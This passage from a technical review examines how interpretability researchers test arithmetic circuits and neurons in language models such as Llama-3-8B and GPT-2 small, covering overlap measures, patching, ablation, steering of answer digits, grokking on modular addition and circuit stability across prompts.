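Some of the overlap figures are probably too low. In layer 15, the lists for the tens digit share 4% of the top 50, 2% of the top 100 and 0.2% of the top 1,000, which is exactly two neurons in each case. Two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70, so full lists would be very unlikely to share only two. At least one list probably contained fewer neurons than the stated length, but the percentage was still calculated by dividing by that length. The hundreds lists in layer 19 show no sign of this problem, and they share 44.8% of the top 1,000.

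A high score doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. Baeumel and colleagues tested use separately by replacing the activations of whole groups of neurons within one operation, but they did not test the addition neurons on subtraction or the reverse. The groups were also much larger than the top-100 lists, covering 60.3% of the neurons in a layer on average for addition, so the overlap between the lists is weak evidence of how much the groups overlap.

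The choice of overlap measure can also change the conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared a 53-edge circuit for detecting a wrong final answer with a 245-edge circuit for detecting a wrong calculation, and found that they share 49 edges. Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit gives an overlap of 0.92, which makes the circuits look nearly identical. Dividing by the number of edges that appear in either circuit gives 49/249, or 0.20, which makes them look mostly separate. They therefore also ran a keep-only test on the shared edges. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, these edges preserved 79% of the original performance on wrong calculations and 83% on wrong final answers, which is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than either overlap figure.

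### Trying each circuit on the other tasks

Kisako and colleagues tested a larger set of tasks this way. They extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on 500 pairs of prompts per task, and then tested every circuit on every task. To test the spelling circuit on calculation, for example, they ran the model on one calculation and replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a second calculation that had a different answer. They scored each circuit by faithfulness, with the model's behaviour on the second calculation as the floor.

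The next table gives part of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges. The calculations have three terms, such as "2 * 12 + 3". The subject–verb agreement task is to choose the verb form that matches the subject, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

| Circuit found on | Calculation | Calculation in words | Spelling out | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
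| Calculation | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Calculation in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 |

The circuits for calculation in digits and in words do almost equally well on both tasks. The form of the problem therefore seems to matter less than the need to calculate, which fits Stolfo and colleagues' finding about neurons. Circuits transfer much less well between arithmetic and language. The calculation circuit scores −0.01 on choosing between "he" and "she", where that task's own circuit scores 0.99, and the pronoun circuit scores 0.17 on calculation. Kisako and colleagues conclude from this double dissociation that the model processes language and arithmetic in largely separate circuits.

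The separation between calculating and spelling out is less clear. The spelling circuit scores 0.41 on calculation, which is 71% of the calculation circuit's score of about 0.58. As in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a circuit must score above about 0.5 to favour the right answer, if the two prompts in a pair are about equally easy. On this reading, the modest gap in scores separates a calculation circuit that slightly favours the right answer from a spelling circuit that still favours the wrong one. The 71% figure alone could miss this difference and suggest that most of the calculation circuit only reads the expression.

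Using circuits of one fixed size also makes the comparison uneven. With 2.5% of the edges, the spelling circuit scores 0.98 on its own task and probably contains edges it doesn't need, while the calculation circuit scores only 0.58 and is probably missing edges it needs. Kisako and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Qwen3-8B with the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task. The spelling circuits then did worse on other tasks, which is expected if the fixed size had given them unneeded edges.

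The heat maps by Kisako and colleagues also distort the results by dividing each score by the score of the task's own circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for finding the first term to calculate scores only 0.24 on its own task. A circuit for naming categories, such as "flower" after "Roses, and other", scores 0.26 on the same task. After the division, the category circuit appears to do the arithmetic task better than the arithmetic circuit, although both do it badly. They warn that small denominators can have this effect, and they publish the undivided scores.

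They also warn against relying on overlap counts. Most of their circuits share few edges, yet some work fairly well on each other's tasks. They suggest that a few important edges may serve several tasks, and that a plain count weights all edges equally. A low count is therefore weak evidence that two circuits work independently.

These results don't separate one operation from another, because the calculations mix addition, subtraction and multiplication. The same design could separate them if each operator had its own task. Knockouts would also help, because a large circuit found on subtraction could be sufficient for addition without being necessary for it.

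### A set of features for mathematics

Tests on broad benchmarks address a different kind of specificity. In the preprint *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study how training on mathematics changes small Qwen models. They identified a small set of features linked to arithmetic reasoning. Ablating them substantially reduced mathematical accuracy, while ablating matched formatting features or random features had negligible effects.

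The formatting control matters because a benchmark score can change even if the model's ability to calculate does not. In the same study, the researchers took the features that training had strengthened and added their directions to the model as it was before training. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, but the share that were correct in any format changed only modestly. An ablation could likewise lower a score by disrupting how the model formats its answers. However, ablating the formatting features had a negligible effect, so disrupted formatting probably does not explain the damage from ablating the arithmetic features.

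Du and colleagues ablate a feature only at tokens where it is active, by subtracting what it contributes to the residual stream. If the feature is never active on a history question, the ablation can't change the answer. A feature can therefore pass a control on unrelated tasks more easily than an attention head can, because a head produces some output on every prompt. Passing still shows the feature is inactive or unimportant on those tasks, but a report should state how often the feature is active on them.

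A mathematics benchmark also covers much more than arithmetic. The model has to read the problem, decide which calculations to do and write out the steps. A set of features that passes the control may contribute to any of these tasks, so the result does not justify assigning it to addition or multiplication.

### One set of neurons for four kinds of addition

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B work across tasks that look quite different. The researchers found the part of the residual stream that controls the answer to sums such as "34+52=", then selected the neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output points most strongly into it. The same procedure gave 26 neurons for questions about hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of these neurons were among the 28.

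They zeroed the 28 neurons in one test and all the remaining neurons in the same MLP in another. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers questions that add at most one full cycle, such as up to twelve months. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost when they zeroed the 28 neurons.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Chance | Above-chance accuracy lost |
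|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 | 66% |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 | 61% |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 | 48% |

Correcting for chance is necessary because a model that guesses among seven weekdays is right far more often than one that guesses among two hundred sums. After this correction, the neurons account for about half or more of the performance on every task, with the largest share on plain numbers. Zeroing them also lowered accuracy on rephrased questions, such as one about the date of a birthday.

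All four tasks are additions, so the results support the claim that the neurons are used for addition in several settings, but not that they are used only for addition. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as which month comes four months before July, and the table has no column for subtraction, multiplication or copying a number.

Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. They would probably help with subtraction too, without any adjustment, because the sum and the difference of two whole numbers are always both odd or both even, as with 52+34=86 and 52−34=18.

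### Shared components and shared stages

A model could have operator-specific circuits even if its operations share some components. For every operation, the model has to bring two numbers to the last position and turn a result into a token. It could use the same heads and late neurons for these stages and different neurons for the calculation in between.

A model could use the same component to add and subtract. Since 52−34 is the same as 52+(−34), the model might reverse the sign of the second operand and then use the same neurons for both operations. Ablating those neurons would harm addition and subtraction equally, and the part specific to subtraction would be the earlier component that reverses the sign. Nobody appears to have shown that a large language model subtracts this way, but the possibility explains why a set of neurons can carry out a real calculation even if ablating it harms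 two operations equally.

Patching between operations can help identify the shared stage. For example, a researcher could run the model on "60+34=" but replace one component's activation with its activation from "52−34=". The model's answer would then depend on what that component passes on.

| What the component carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| First operand | 52+34 = 86 |
| Second operand | 60+34 = 94, as before |
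| Operator | 60−34 = 26 |
| Result | 18 |

Suppose a researcher copies a component's activation from a run on "52 − 34" into a run on "60 + 34". If the model then answers 86, the component carries the first operand in a form that both operations can use. If it answers 18, the component carries a finished result, and the operations may share only the output stage. Knocking out the component would probably harm both operations in either case. An answer of 94 is ambiguous because the component may carry the second operand, which is 34 in both prompts, or may play no part. To distinguish these, the researcher needs another pair of prompts in which the second operand differs.

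In a similar experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the layer-18 state from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. Such transfers produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Together with the transfers in the other direction, these results are strong evidence that the tasks share a stage that represents an ordinary sum. Repeating the experiment with subtraction would show whether that stage also represents differences.

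To test whether an operation has components of its own, a researcher can divide the components found on addition into those that also appear in the subtraction circuit and those that don't, then ablate each group on both operations. Li and Subramani did much the same for addition and five tasks outside arithmetic. If the components unique to addition and those unique to subtraction produce a double dissociation on matched problems, the operations have specific components as well as shared ones. If ablating either group produces no larger a difference between the two operations than ablating random sets does, "addition circuit" is the wrong name for the components found on addition.

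Testing the heads found only on addition separately from those shared with other operations is likely to matter in practice. Nikankin and colleagues' four circuits for Llama-3-8B list 38 attention heads in total, but only 22 are distinct, so some heads must belong to more than one circuit. Knocking out the whole addition circuit would remove heads that other operations also use, so any damage to those operations would be little evidence about the heads found only on addition.

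## Testing which computation the component performs

A component could pass every test described so far without adding anything. Suppose the layer-18 MLP adds 34 and 52, and a group of neurons in layer 22 reads the sum from the residual stream and raises the logit of 86. Knocking out that group harms addition more than knocking out matched random neurons does, and a circuit that leaves the group out fails the keep-only test. If the results of subtraction reach the output by another route, the group also passes the specificity tests.

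Those tests measure how far an intervention moves the model from the right answer. To find out whether a component performs a calculation or only relays information, a researcher has to state what it computes, work out the exact answer an intervention should produce, and check whether the model gives that answer. This test is strongest when the predicted answer is wrong, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce one particular wrong number.

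For example, a researcher could run the model on a base prompt, "34+52=" (answer 86), and insert values from a source prompt, "20+21=" (answer 41). If she knows which directions in the residual stream carry each quantity, she can replace one quantity at a time.

| What she replaces | Answer if the component adds | Answer if it relays a finished sum |
|---|---|---|
| The second operand, just before the component | 34+21 = 55 | 86 |
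| The result, just before the component | 86 | 41 |
| The result, just after the component | 41 | 41 |

Most patching experiments replace a component's output, as in the last row, where both accounts predict 41. The accounts predict different results only in the first two rows. Feucht and colleagues' results from just before and just after the layer-18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B fit the middle column.

### Changing one digit of the answer

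Baeumel and colleagues tested whether models compute each digit of a result separately by predicting specific wrong answers. Their base prompt was 347+231 (578), and their source prompt was 261+512 (773). They replaced the base prompt's activations with those from the source prompt for neurons that respond to the units digits, at the last position in layers 15 to 24 of Llama-3-8B. If these neurons determine only the units digit of the result, the answer should change from 578 to 573, whereas other accounts of the neurons predict other answers.

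| What the neurons carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 578 |
| The units digit of the first operand | 341+231 = 572 |
| The units digit of the second operand | 347+232 = 579 |
| The units digit of the result, or of both operands | 573 |
| The whole result | 773 |

The model did answer 573 in this example. The main experiments used 200 pairs without carries for each operation. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted number. OLMo 2 7B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

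| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama-3-70B, addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

A model that answered with random three-digit numbers would match the prediction about once in 900 attempts, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. But the prediction failed more often than it held in ten of the eighteen cases. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds for including neurons and reported the best one for each case, apparently choosing it on the same pairs they used to calculate the figures.

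The failures differ between models. In Llama-3-70B, the original answer often kept most of its probability. For the tens digit in subtraction, its probability fell by only 15 percentage points, which suggests that neurons outside the group also represent that digit. In Llama-3-8B, patching the units neurons on additions lowered the original answer's probability by 79 points. Of these, 31 went to the predicted answer. Another 11 went to the number with both the units and tens digits of the source result, so the units neurons are not fully separate from the tens. About 30 points went to numbers that no mixture of the two results' digits can produce.

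Replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons (about 60% of a layer for addition in Llama-3-8B) would probably also change the answer. But there is no reason to expect it to change only the units digit, so the hybrid answers are good evidence that the groups are specialized by digit.

They are weaker evidence about where the model adds the digits. In the main experiments, the two prompts shared an operand, as in 123+456 and 123+562. The expected answer is then 575 whether the neurons encode the second operand's units digit or the result's units digit. Baeumel and colleagues ran the test with each operand shared in turn and got similar results, which rules out a group that encodes only one operand. A group that encodes both operands' digits would still pass, as would later neurons that receive a result digit computed earlier. In Yan's experiments, the sum was already in the residual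 stream of Llama-3-8B by layer 17, so some neurons in layers 15 to 24 probably only pass it on.

Sums with carries provide a sharper test of whether a component performs the full addition or only supplies a digit. Baeumel and colleagues patched the activations of the units neurons from 347+415 (762) into 347+231 (578). If these neurons fully added 7 and 5, they would produce a 2 and carry a 1 to the tens, giving 582. If they supplied only the units digit, the result would be 572. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. Similarly, when the tens neurons were patched from 347+482 (829), the probability of 528 rose more than that of 628. The intact model gets sums with carries right, so it must handle the carry somewhere else, and saying that the units neurons "add the units digits" overstates what they do.

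In Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, the same intervention on the hundreds digit raised the probability of the source's digit by about 90 percentage points. The group of neurons it targeted contains 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer on average, and Baeumel and colleagues call their own result somewhat trivial.

### Neurons assigned to numerical patterns

Nikankin and colleagues propose a different account, in which Llama-3-8B adds using many "heuristics" rather than a single method. Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern and promotes the answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is most active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. On "226−68=" it slightly raises the logits of 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to even operands or to results that leave a given remainder. Only the right answer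 gets support from most of these neurons.

They compared the prompts on which each neuron contributes most with the prompts that fit each pattern, and assigned the neuron to the pattern if the overlap exceeded 0.6. This covered 91% of the 3,200 neurons they had kept for each operation.

In their first test, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons assigned to one pattern and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others. According to the researchers, the loss was only partial because some neurons don't respond to every prompt they should, and because other patterns still support the right answer.

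In their second test, they listed the patterns that the prompt "226−68=" fits, zeroed the neurons that best match those patterns, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. As a control, they zeroed the same number of neurons, drawn at random from those that match patterns the prompt doesn't fit. Zeroing the chosen neurons reduced accuracy much more. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 of the chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

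One can object that the result follows from how the neurons were chosen. A neuron assigned to results between 150 and 180 is active on those prompts by definition, and zeroing a neuron that is already near zero changes almost nothing. For neurons that respond to both operands, the assignment also depends on how much the neuron raises the logit of the right answer. If neurons are selected because they promote 158, removing them on problems whose answer is 158 is bound to make that answer less likely.

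The random control addresses part of this objection. Its neurons come from the same pool of important arithmetic neurons, so it shows that removing just any equally large set from that pool wouldn't do the same damage. But the control neurons belong to patterns that the prompt doesn't fit, so many of them are probably almost inactive on it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having the right pattern from the effect of being active.

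A fairer control would use neurons that have no assigned pattern but are just as active on the prompt and write just as strongly to the residual stream. Only 9% of the pool qualifies, about 18 neurons per layer, so a researcher would have to test smaller sets or search outside the pool.

The tests show that these small contributions add up to enough to decide the answer, which the selection didn't guarantee. The neurons are also chosen by a stated rule, without measuring each one's effect on the prompt being tested. The tests don't include a prediction of what kind of wrong answer to expect. If the model loses the neurons for even results on "226−68=", it should tend to answer with an odd number close to 158, but accuracy would count that as wrong in the same way as an answer of 12.

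### Steering a digit to a chosen value

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, a later study of the same kind of neurons, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do predict the new answer. They selected the 320 neurons in layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B with the largest effects on addition. Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%, averaged over three draws. They used the following steps to change the answer to "120+16=" from 136 to 137.

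1. Train a linear classifier to predict the last digit of the result from the 320 activations. It was right more than 90% of the time.
2. Use the classifier's weights to rank the neurons by how much they matter for each digit.
3. Zero the 50 highest-ranked neurons for results that end in 6.
4. Set the 50 highest-ranked neurons for results that end in 7 to their average activation on such results.

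They repeated this for every pair of different digits. The table gives the average success rates.

| Model and operation | Digit changed | Neurons per digit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, addition | Units | 50 | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, addition | Tens | 50 | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, addition | Hundreds | 100 | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, subtraction | Units | 150 | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, addition | Units | 50 | 49.4% |
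| Llama-3-70B, addition | Units | 50 or 640 (text and table disagree) | 42.3% |

The intervention can change up to 100 of the 320 neurons, rather than the headline 50, because it treats the old digit and the new one separately. Du, Zheng and colleagues also don't make clear whether the other digits had to stay the same for a change to count as a success. If they didn't, an answer of 997 would count as a success for changing 136 into 137, and a model giving random numbers would succeed about 10% of the time, far below 81.4%. The paper mentions that one alternative ranking did much better than random, but it gives no success rate for steering with random neurons.

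Changing a final 8 into a 7 worked 99.9% of the time, but changing a 9 into a 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. Changing a 9 into a 0 worked 99.4% of the time, although 9 and 0 are at opposite ends of the list of digits. This would be expected if the model arranges the digits in a circle, where 9 is next to 0 and opposite 4. If each digit had its own independent set of neurons, the success rate shouldn't depend on the distance between digits. Du, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a helical representation of numbers, which would include such a circle, but they leave this for later work.

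They also applied the method to the 388 answers the model got wrong, and steering the units digit towards the right value corrected 213 of them. The neurons evidently control the units digit even when the model makes a mistake. This isn't a practical way to repair a model, because someone has to know the right answer first.

Neurons that control a digit of the answer may only relay it. Many of the 320 neurons are in late layers, and setting them to their average for results that end in 7 may just write a 7 into the answer. Du, Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing the calculation when they also shifted neurons tied to the operands' last digits, by amounts that add up to the intended change. This raised the success rate by 2.4 to 13.4 points on five difficult pairs of digits. Neurons tied to the operands therefore contribute a little, but most of the control comes from neurons tied to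 the result.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

If a model makes mistakes on its own, researchers can use them to test a proposed circuit without having to cause errors by intervening. If the circuit describes how the model subtracts, running the circuit alone should give the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. A circuit that answers correctly where the model fails is performing a different computation from the model's.

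In a preprint, Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that four name-task circuits reproduce nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. They score only two candidate names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the correct name. The usual faithfulness score doesn't reveal these failures, partly because GPT-2 small errs on fewer than 1% of the prompts. The hand-built circuit, for example, scores 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the errors.

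When a model makes a mistake, the margin between its two leading candidates tends to be small, so a small disturbance can change its choice. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin. On the name task, the gap between the circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers and on errors remained in all their comparisons. For the hand-built circuit under mean ablation, it shrank only from 84.3 to 80.1 points. On multiple-choice science questions, matching sometimes removed the gap. One circuit for Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers but on only 46.7% of those with matched margins, lower than its 54.9% on errors.

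The hand-built circuit for the name task reproduced few of GPT-2 small's errors because it left out parts of the network that lead the model to the wrong name. Adding attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points. Matched random additions raised it to between 17.3% and 41.3%.

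The only arithmetic task in the study is subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B, with answers from 0 to 99. The circuits score almost perfectly on the measures from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, with a CPR of 0.9954 and a CMD of 0.0036. But the model gets 944 of the 1,000 test problems right, so a circuit could reproduce none of the 56 errors with little effect on those averages. The study reports agreement on the errors only in a plot. With 56 errors, an agreement of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Matching on margin leaves only 20 errors, which increases the margin of error to about 22 points. It is therefore unclear whether subtraction circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. Addition provided even fewer errors to compare, since the model made only seven on the test problems.

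Nikankin and colleagues tested their account using the model's mistakes. They expected the model to fail on problems that match too few of its neurons' patterns. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems answered wrongly had more matching neurons on average, which counts against that explanation. The results fit their second guess better, that the neurons contribute less to the right answer when the model fails, though the difference in total contribution was slight. This may explain why the model misses the right answer, but not why it gives a particular wrong one. A stricter test would add up the neurons' contributions to every candidate number and check whether the model's actual wrong answer has the highest total.

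### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how a network adds, though the network is very small. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which wraps around so that 100+20 gives 7. They claim that the network represents numbers as angles and calculates the sum in three steps. For a frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns, so 120 and 7 have the same angle.

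1. The embeddings represent a and b by the cosines and sines of w·a and w·b.
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c a contribution of cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network studied in most detail uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not separate the candidate answers clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998, but at frequency 35 it gets −0.99. When the network adds the cosines, the right answer stands out because only it has a cosine of 1 at every frequency.

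This account predicts which frequencies the network needs. Nanda and colleagues tested it by measuring the loss with only the five key frequencies kept (the restricted loss) and with only those five removed (the excluded loss). Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These are the keep-only and knockout tests applied to frequencies instead of heads or neurons.

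Researchers usually run these two tests on the logits, where they show which frequencies the answer depends on but not how the network combined a and b. The evidence for the second step comes from the MLP, which the output matrices read along ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency. According to the identity, each cosine direction should contain the product of cosines and the product of sines with equal weights and opposite signs. For frequency 14, the fitted weights are 44.6 and −43.6. Across the ten directions, the predicted function explains 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation.

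Nanda and colleagues also replaced the logits with the formula from the third step, fitting one number for each frequency. The formula explains 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million logits, and the replacement lowered the loss on test problems from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 4.7×10⁻⁸. No study of a large language model has matched an arithmetic circuit this closely to a formula.

The trained network makes hardly any mistakes, but it makes many earlier in training. It first memorizes its training problems and learns to answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Both the restricted and the excluded loss improved steadily before this happened. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network builds the circular mechanism gradually while memorized answers still interfere, and that the sudden improvement comes when training removes the memorized part. Their account therefore also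 explains errors the network made earlier in training.

### What later work has changed

Nanda and colleagues' tests of the key frequencies had no random baseline. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a preprint on addition modulo 31, adds one by keeping or removing randomly drawn frequencies, averaged over 20 draws per network. It also intervenes on the frequencies of the network's input, so it tests what the calculation uses and not only what the logits contain. It ranks the frequencies using the first layer's weights and no test data, which avoids the winner's curse. Networks trained with an ordinary rule and with a modified one both relied on a small set of frequencies, though those trained with the modified rule relied on more of them.

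Subtraction fits the account less well. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports the same two tests on small transformers. For modular subtraction, keeping only the key frequencies made the loss clearly worse, and removing some of the minor frequencies also hurt performance. Neither happened for addition. Evidence about how a network adds therefore doesn't establish that it subtracts in the same way, even though subtraction is addition with a reversed sign.

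Networks can also combine angles in more than one way. Later researchers distinguished "clock" networks, which follow the steps above, from "pizza" networks, which calculate the answer somewhat differently. Pizza networks also depend on a few frequencies, so keeping or removing frequencies probably wouldn't distinguish the two. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that appears in every set. Whether two networks perform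 the same computation then depends on how much detail the claim includes.

Circles also appear in Llama-3.1-8B, but they differ from those we would expect based on the small network. If the model worked out months on a circle of twelve, questions whose sums are 9 and 21 should leave it in the same state, because both lead to September. Feucht and colleagues copied the layer 18 state from each question into ordinary addition prompts and got different numbers for the two sums. They found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, and the 28 neurons described earlier fall into clusters that each handle one period.

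The researchers then tested the circles by predicting how moving the model's state along them would change its answers. They located the circles using plain additions, then ran the model on questions such as "What is four months after March?" On every relevant circle, they moved the state from the position for 7 to the position for 6, which should change the answer from July to June. The probability shifted towards the predicted answers for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

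To get this result, they had to scale the circles up to ten times their natural size. If the circles carried the whole sum, their natural size should be enough. Other parts of the state may therefore also carry the sum, or the measured directions may capture the circles only roughly. For this reason, the researchers call their story "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work from Goodfire, the company where much of the team is based.

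## Repeating the analysis with other data, methods and models

The tests so far examine the components found by one search. A search with other prompts or settings might have found different components, in which case a claim about the first set may reflect the search as much as the network. Researchers can check this by repeating the whole search, including the selection of components, and changing one thing at a time. Which results should stay the same depends on what they change.

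| What the researcher changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | Nearly all the components, and the circuit's answers |
| The wording | The components that calculate, though not those that read the question |
| The number of digits | The components that calculate, if the claim covers numbers of any length |
| The search method | The components with the largest effects |
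| The replacement value | The components that carry the operands and compute the result (those that carry the operator may drop out if the replacement values already contain it) |
| The size threshold | The smaller circuit should lie mostly inside the larger one |
| The model | The order of the stages, since heads and neurons in different models have no one-to-one match |

### Overlap and behaviour

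The usual measure of agreement between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard index, the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two searches for addition each return five heads, three of which appear in both lists. The lists contain seven different heads, so their Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43, even though the circuits share 60% of their heads. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share 89% of their parts.

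The index is easier to interpret alongside its chance level and its maximum. Two random sets of five heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small have an average index of about 0.02. The index for a circuit of 50 edges and one of 200 can't exceed 0.25, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. So when only the size threshold changes, the share of the smaller circuit that reappears in the larger one is more useful than the index.

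Two circuits can share few parts and still behave alike. In the earlier ten-neuron example, two of the seven-neuron circuits can have a Jaccard index of only 0.4, yet both answer 86. Circuits that share nearly all their parts can also behave differently. Deleting the only edge that brings in the second operand from a 100-edge addition circuit leaves it unable to add, but its Jaccard index with the original is 0.99.

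*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a preprint by Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), shows that overlap between circuits can be misleading. They studied a copying task much like Huang's and varied only how common the words were. They extracted three circuits for each of five word samples in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different edges. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of word also helped with the others, and the edges shared by the circuits for most word samples recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

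Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. This makes their negative result on copying much more convincing, although the tests could have missed small effects or differences at the level of token positions.

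They also found that many evaluations keep all of a head's outgoing edges if any one of them belongs to the circuit. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own edges. Two quite different circuits can score equally well because the test restores edges that neither contains.

### New prompts of the same kind

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the data change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement. For each, they drew 100 bootstrap samples (datasets sampled with replacement from the original prompts) and reran the entire circuit search on each one. They also tried new datasets from the same source and paraphrased prompts. The table shows averages over models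 and tasks.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The order of the rows is surprising, because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size. The datasets may have differed in size, and the last row leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The circuits' outputs also often differed from the model's, which makes the low overlap less worrying for circuits that work well.

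The instability starts with variation between individual prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search still needs a cutoff. If it keeps the top 200 edges, a tiny change in the averages can swap the 200th edge with the 201st.

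Part of this noise comes from the approximation, and a better approximation can reduce it. In the preprint *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) call the effect of new prompts "resampling variance" and trace some of it to how integrated gradients score an edge. The method averages the gradient over the steps between the two prompts, then multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and then stays at 4, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 9 in the second. The average gradient is 5, so the score is 4 × 5 = 20, even though the activation did not change in the step where the gradient was large.

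Their alternative multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds the products, which gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 4. They tested it on four models by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and comparing the circuits each sample produced. The new method's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and were about equally faithful.

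### Other wordings and single prompts

Wu and colleagues call the second kind of variance rephrasing variance. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with high overlap within each group and almost none between them. They saw a similar dependence on templates in the other tasks and in a small Pythia model. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, they conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task.

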